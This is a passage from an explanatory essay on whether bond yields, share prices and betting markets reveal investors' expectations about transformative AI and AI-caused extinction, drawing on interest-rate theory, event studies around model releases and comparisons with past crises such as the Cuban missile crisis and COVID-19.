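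When only one country is in danger, foreign investors can therefore keep its prices in line with the risk, even if local investors ignore it. In an extinction no country is safe, so every investor is in the New Yorker's position.

If a catastrophe would spare some places, investors can move their money there. During the North Korean tensions of 2017, according to the columnist James Saft, South Korean shares fell 4%, the S&P 500 about 2% and an index of world shares as much as 1.5%. Investors evidently thought that some markets had more to lose than others. In 1962 they also marked down companies based in large American cities more than those elsewhere. Such differences are useful evidence because a general change in interest rates or attitudes to risk cannot easily explain them, but they would not exist for a disaster that was expected to destroy every asset.

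People who forecast smaller catastrophes well can also profit from them. Ackman had far more money to invest after March 2020, so his opinion could have a larger effect on prices the next time. But someone who correctly fears extinction becomes relatively poorer. After 15 years, the woman in the earlier example has about $84,000 less than a neighbour who started with the same savings and ignored the danger. If many people behave as she does, those who are not worried will own a growing share of the world's wealth.

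The incentive problem can arise even in catastrophes that most people survive. The Diff argues that mortgage traders are bad at pricing securities whose value depends on the mortgage business collapsing, because they would lose their jobs before they could benefit from being right. But a hedge fund or an investor in another industry can make that bet and expect to be paid.

Tabarrok thought that a betting market could still reveal the chance of a nuclear war. That could work for a war that left the exchange and most of its customers intact, as with the contracts on Saddam Hussein's removal in 2003. But it would not work for extinction, because a contract that pays $1 after everyone is dead is worth nothing to its owner. The only reason to buy it would be to resell it at a higher price.

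## What have markets said about AI, and how is their silence read?

In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued from long-term interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI for decades. They defined transformative AI as AI that would either drastically speed up economic growth or endanger humanity by pursuing goals its makers never intended. They posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, turned it into an academic paper that November and have kept revising it, most recently in June 2026. Later work has made the bond market's calm harder to interpret. One study finds that bond yields fall when AI companies release new models, whereas their argument implies that yields should rise.

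### Low rates and two explanations

The argument starts from the previous section's rule that the real interest rate rises with expected growth and with the yearly risk of extinction. Growth raises the rate because people who expect to be far richer in 2050 have little reason to save now. Long-term real rates should therefore be high if investors expected either a boom or extinction. In the academic version, Chow and colleagues define the good outcome as growth of more than 30% a year and the bad one as extinction. With impatience of 1% and a γ of 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% lifts the real rate from 3% to 31%.

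Actual rates were far below that. The yield on 30-year American inflation-protected bonds averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%, so buyers who held it to maturity would lose money after inflation. Real rates never went above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues used.

Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for this. Investors may be right, in which case transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years. Or investors are wrong, and anyone who knows it can borrow cheaply now or bet that rates will rise. The researchers guessed that such a mistake would leave at least $1 trillion in potential profit in the US Treasury market alone. They thought it reasonable to start by assuming that markets are efficient, but presented their argument as one model among several that people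 should weigh.

The 31% figure assumes that everybody is certain of the boom, and it would be much lower if they had doubts. If savers were sure that growth of 30% a year would begin in 20 years, the 30-year real yield would be almost 12%. If they gave it a 20% chance, the yield would be 2.7%, compared with 2.0% if they gave it no chance. The yield rises so little because a 20% chance of a boom can lower the bond's price by at most 20%, even if the boom would make the bond's payment worthless to savers.

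Fear of extinction is about as hard to see in interest rates. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median machine-learning researcher among those who replied gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median forecast for when AI would outperform people at every task was about 2059. Spread evenly over the 37 years from 2022 to 2059, a 10% risk is about 0.3% a year, which would add 0.3 points to real rates. Low yields in 2022 therefore don't show that investors disagreed with these researchers about extinction.

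Market prices are much better evidence against the most alarming forecasts than against milder ones. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years implies a hazard rate of 6.9% a year, which is very hard to reconcile with a ten-year real yield of 1.6%, at least if savers act on what they believe. Chow and colleagues also thought that prices most clearly contradicted forecasts of transformative AI within ten years.

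### Do real rates follow growth and the fear of death?

Many economists had found only a weak link between growth and real interest rates, or even a negative one. Chow and colleagues blame how those earlier studies measured real rates, usually by estimating expected inflation from past inflation. They used yields from inflation-linked bonds instead. For a wider sample, they used surveys of professional forecasters from 89 countries on ten-year growth and inflation expectations, and subtracted an estimate of default risk.

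Real yields on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 percentage points higher when forecasters expected one point more growth, but only 0.2 points higher in the wider sample. Chow and colleagues put more trust in their comparisons of changes over time, in which real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by 0.53 on average, for each extra point of expected growth. At that average rate, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates. That is half of what the simple rule predicts, but the rise would still be obvious.

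This is a large extrapolation. To keep out noisy data, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between one survey and the next, though they report similar results with those cases included. The jump to 30% growth is more than fifty times larger than that cutoff. Expected growth also accounts for only 1% to 10% of the variation in real-rate changes.

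Chow and colleagues also compared real yields with the growth that followed in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher yields tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. By this pattern, the American ten-year yield at the end of 2022 pointed to average growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, and the British yield of −0.2% pointed to 0.7%. They warn against taking these numbers literally, because the periods overlap heavily and each country has only two to four separate decades of data.

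A search for studies of real interest rates and existential risk found essentially none, so the evidence comes instead from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened lives, people saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had been too pessimistic about their chances of survival invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their beliefs. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

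These studies make it plausible that people who expect to die sooner save less. But an investor who worries about AI has only other people's arguments to rely on, not a test result like the one a carrier of the Huntington's gene has.

### One yield, many possible futures

Even if savers act on their expectations, a single yield can't show what they expect. The table applies the interest-rate rule to a 30-year inflation-protected bond with one payment at the end, again with impatience of 1% and a γ of 1.

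| What savers expect over the 30 years | Real yield |
|---|---|
| Growth of 1% a year | 2.0% |
| No growth | 1.0% |
| A 20% chance of 30% growth in the last ten years, otherwise 1% | 2.7% |
| A 20% chance of extinction, otherwise growth of 1% | 2.7% |
| An even chance of ending up ten times richer or half as rich | 0.8% |
| The same gamble, with a 30% chance of extinction on top | 2.0% |

The prospect of explosive growth affects interest rates in almost the same way as the prospect of extinction, because lenders would have little use for the repaid money if they were very rich or dead.

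In the fifth row, AI will either make a saver ten times richer or take his job and halve his income. On average he will be more than five times richer, yet he accepts a lower yield than someone who expects no growth, because a dollar would be worth much more to him if he lost his job. Adding a 30% chance of extinction raises the yield he requires to 2.0%, the same as for someone who expects nothing unusual to happen.

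It would be a coincidence if the opposing effects balanced exactly. In October 1962 they were so large that only an exact balance could have hidden them. In the case of AI, each amounts to about one percentage point over 30 years, so a rough balance would be enough to hide them, since ordinary changes in yields are about as large.

### Bond yields around new AI models

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so it may help to look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for major releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The 2025 working paper covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and the July 2026 version covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

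Long-term Treasury yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers often had early access.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the changes by repeating the calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates in each year as there were real releases. After allowing for the number of bonds they tested, chance alone would produce changes this large about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time with 30 days on either side.

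They then split the releases using Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Nearly all of the fall in yields came around those 17 releases. Luck alone would produce a change as large as the one around them 0.7% of the time with the shorter window and 4% of the time with the longer one. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

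Disappointing news about AI didn't raise yields, though it should have if encouraging news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the 13 releases counted as disappointing weren't really so. On a separate Metaculus question, the forecast probability of human-level AI arriving before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases and 1.3 points around the 17 encouraging ones.

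The result holds up in several checks, including controls for economic news and market volatility. It also holds when any single release is removed, though it can lose statistical significance when two or three are removed. Overlap between releases is a bigger worry. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so with the longer window, a typical day that year fell within the windows of three or four releases. The statistical method divides each day's change among them, but this works fully only if yields respond to every release in the same way.

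In the simplest model, each release either lowered the annual growth investors expected by 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to a drop of 1.5 points in expected annual growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome.

A sceptical reader might find neither easy to believe, and the arithmetic supports that doubt about the second. For the yearly risk to fall by 2.9 points, it must have started at 2.9% or more, which means an almost 60% chance within 30 years. Under the simple rule, a risk that high would have put real rates in late 2022 well above 1.6%.

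A greater risk of extinction should lower the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds by the same proportion, since neither would pay anyone afterwards. Around the releases, long-term ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-protected ones, so a change in extinction risk can't fully explain the price changes. Investors may also have begun to expect less inflation in the distant future.

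Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extended the test to models that anyone can download and run. According to Andrews and Farboodi, he found, like them, that yields fell around the release of closed models, but he also found that they rose around the release of open ones. Investors may care about who will control the technology and keep the profits, since general optimism or pessimism about AI would not obviously produce that difference.

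### Could good news about AI lower interest rates?

In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker argues that growth from AI could lower interest rates because it brings better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar buys a slightly sharper television today but would buy an extra year of healthy life in 2045, people should save more for 2045, and interest rates should fall. Chow and colleagues discuss a milder version, in which new goods keep faster growth from raising rates but don't lower them. Neither version weakens their argument about extinction, because people would not be alive to buy the new goods.

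Competition for wealth could push rates the other way. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that when AI replaces workers, their income goes to whoever controls the AI, and that each household's share depends on its wealth at that moment. Households therefore compete to build wealth beforehand. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition, even though nobody fears extinction. Households accept a poor return on productive capital because it will give them a larger share of the AI income later, so a loan without that benefit presumably has to pay much more to attract them.

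If Maresca is right about this, rates should climb well before any breakthrough, and steady rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect one. But a year later he published a model with the opposite result, the abstract of which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return on shares grows from 6% to more than 20%.

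The new model works much like the gamble in the fifth row of the table. Wealth moves to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may lose their wages. Chow and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection in 2023. They argued that rich investors have more influence on prices, so the winners' wish to spend should dominate. They also argued that an economy could hardly grow by 30% a year without most people gaining. The first argument is weaker if the winners keep their money in shares and leave safe bonds to everyone else.

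Andrews and Farboodi discuss two more ways good news could lower yields. Ricardo Caballero argues that gains from AI go mostly to wealthy households, which save much of them and so increase demand for safe assets. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron introduce their idea that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

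There is little evidence that investors came to see US debt as safer. Insurance against a US default did not become clearly cheaper around the releases. That insurance doesn't cover losses from inflation, the more likely way for holders of US debt to lose money, but inflation-protected yields also fell. The investment firm PIMCO estimates in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that about half of the fall in long-term yields came from a lower term premium, the extra yield investors want for tying up money for many years. If so, at most the other half reflects a change in the interest rates they expect.

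All of these replies concern growth and who benefits from it. In every model that Chow and colleagues review, a higher risk of extinction still raises real rates. So low rates are still some evidence against a widespread fear of extinction, though the evidence is weaker if hopes and worries about jobs are pulling rates down.

### If you expect doom, why not bet on it?

Tyler Cowen asks more bluntly why people who predict that AI will kill everyone aren't betting against the market. He suggests that someone who claims to know better than investors but doesn't try to profit from it may not believe his own forecast.

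Part of the answer is that the trade that fits the theory is a bet against long-term inflation-protected bonds, not against shares. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone and a 70% chance of making a chipmaker worth five times as much. The chipmaker's shares are then worth three and a half times their old price, and a pessimist who had sold them short would be ruined by the rise in price before any catastrophe happened.

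That bet pays only if other investors grow more worried while there is still time to collect the profit, and a small minority of investors can hardly move yields by itself.

Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing while real rates are low and spending the money on making AI safer, which is more useful than a bet. A person who does this, or who changes career for the same reason, is acting on his forecast without noticeably affecting the bond market. Someone who announces a 50% chance of extinction within ten years but keeps paying into a pension he can't draw for thirty can still be embarrassed by Cowen's challenge. But the challenge tests whether he believes his forecast, not whether the forecast is right.

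Winning the bet wouldn't prove much either. The American 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to roughly 2.6% in mid-2025. A 30-year inflation-protected bond with a single payment would have lost about a fifth of its value after inflation, so anyone who bet against it because of the 2023 essay had a good chance of making money. But yields could have risen that much for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. Chow and colleagues also admit to repeatedly violating what they call Cowen's Third Law, that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong".

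### Real yields and AI shares since 2022

If fear of extinction caused the whole rise of one percentage point, investors would have come to expect an additional 26% chance of extinction within 30 years. If faster expected growth caused it, they would have raised their growth forecasts by one point according to the simple rule, or by about two according to the average estimate from the survey data. If larger government debts caused it, they need not have changed their minds about AI.

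The timing of the rise in real yields doesn't favour AI as the explanation. The 30-year real yield rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% by December. ChatGPT had been out for only a month by then, while the Federal Reserve had spent most of the year raising interest rates to fight inflation. The ten-year real yield was only a little higher in mid-2025, at around 2%.

Economists usually explain real interest rates by the balance between how much people want to save and the supply of assets to save in, such as government bonds. Rachel (2025), in *What next for r∗?*, attributes a fall of about 5 percentage points over half a century to changes in both, especially in saving. He notes that recent sharp increases have raised the prospect of a turnaround. More public borrowing would push rates up, and so would heavy spending on data centres and power plants. BQ Prime's *AI Could Have A Surprising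 Effect On Interest Rates* suggests that human-level AI could raise investment by 5% or more of American output. Saving would probably not keep up in the short run, so real rates would rise even before AI made people richer.

In March 2026, Basil Halperin, one of the essay's three authors, was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

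High prices for AI shares might seem to show that investors expect a transformation even if bonds do not. Chow and colleagues give several reasons to be careful:

- Shareholders profit only if humanity survives, so a high share price is compatible with a considerable fear of extinction.
- A government might seize the profits, or a company might have promised to give them away.
- The company that builds transformative AI may not be listed on an exchange.
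- Faster growth raises interest rates as well as profits, and higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today.

Faster expected growth can raise or lower share prices, depending on γ. A share that sells for 20 times its dividend yields 5%. If expected growth rises permanently by one point and γ is 2, the real interest rate rises by two points and the dividend yield has to rise to 6%, so the price falls to about 17 times the dividend. If γ is 0.5, the yield falls to 4.5% and the price rises to about 22 times the dividend. Economists disagree about which value is closer to the truth.

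Andrews and Farboodi also looked at shares, and found no clear reaction to the 30 releases in either the S&P 500 or Nvidia, whose chips several of the AI companies use. They cite a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, which concludes that the amount big technology companies are investing implies high expected growth, with much uncertainty. Managers choose that spending, so it reflects their expectations more directly than those of bondholders.

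No study has yet measured how markets responded to the warnings and training pauses at AI companies in September 2026. Andrews and Farboodi's data end nine months earlier. A pause could lower the risk of extinction, delay the gains from AI, or reveal that the danger is greater than people thought, and these effects would move yields in different directions. One day's change in bond or share prices could not show how much was due to each effect or to that day's other news.

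### AI beside the earlier dangers

The historical cases differ from AI, and from one another, in ways that affect how well investors could judge the risk.

| Danger | Precedent | Length of warning | Disagreement among informed people | Could investors collect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | Several great-power crises that ended peacefully | A month after the assassination, days after the ultimatum | Some thought war too ruinous to happen | Yes, with money abroad |
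| Second World War | A world war 20 years earlier | At least a year | Narrower by late 1938, though the Bank of England's governor still doubted it | Yes, with foreign assets |
| Cuban missile crisis | No nuclear war between great powers | Weeks of tension, then one evening | Wide, and governments lacked crucial facts | Perhaps, if the country recovered |
| COVID-19 | Pandemics that had hardly hurt shares | About a month after the Wuhan lockdown | Mainly over whether China could contain it | Yes |
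| AI extinction | None | Years, perhaps decades | Very wide, over timing and whether the danger is real | No |

Investors priced the risk of catastrophe best before the Second World War, when they had a recent precedent, plenty of time and foreign markets where they could protect their money. With AI they have time, but no recent precedent and no such markets. Time also helps less than it seems to, because a danger that grows slowly barely moves prices from one month to the next.

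Like the Cuban missile crisis, the risk of extinction by AI has no precedent. But Americans in 1962 knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, and they could guess which cities the Soviet Union would attack first. Investors who fear extinction by AI can't choose a safer city, because no city would be spared.

Disagreement about COVID-19 narrowed within days once outbreaks in Italy, Iran and South Korea showed that China had not contained the virus. Disagreement about AI has lasted much longer. In a survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist after 2070. New models may narrow that gap without settling whether such a machine would be dangerous. Investors who think it would be safe can stay in the market as long as the world survives, and those who think it would be dangerous can never collect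 on a bet against them.
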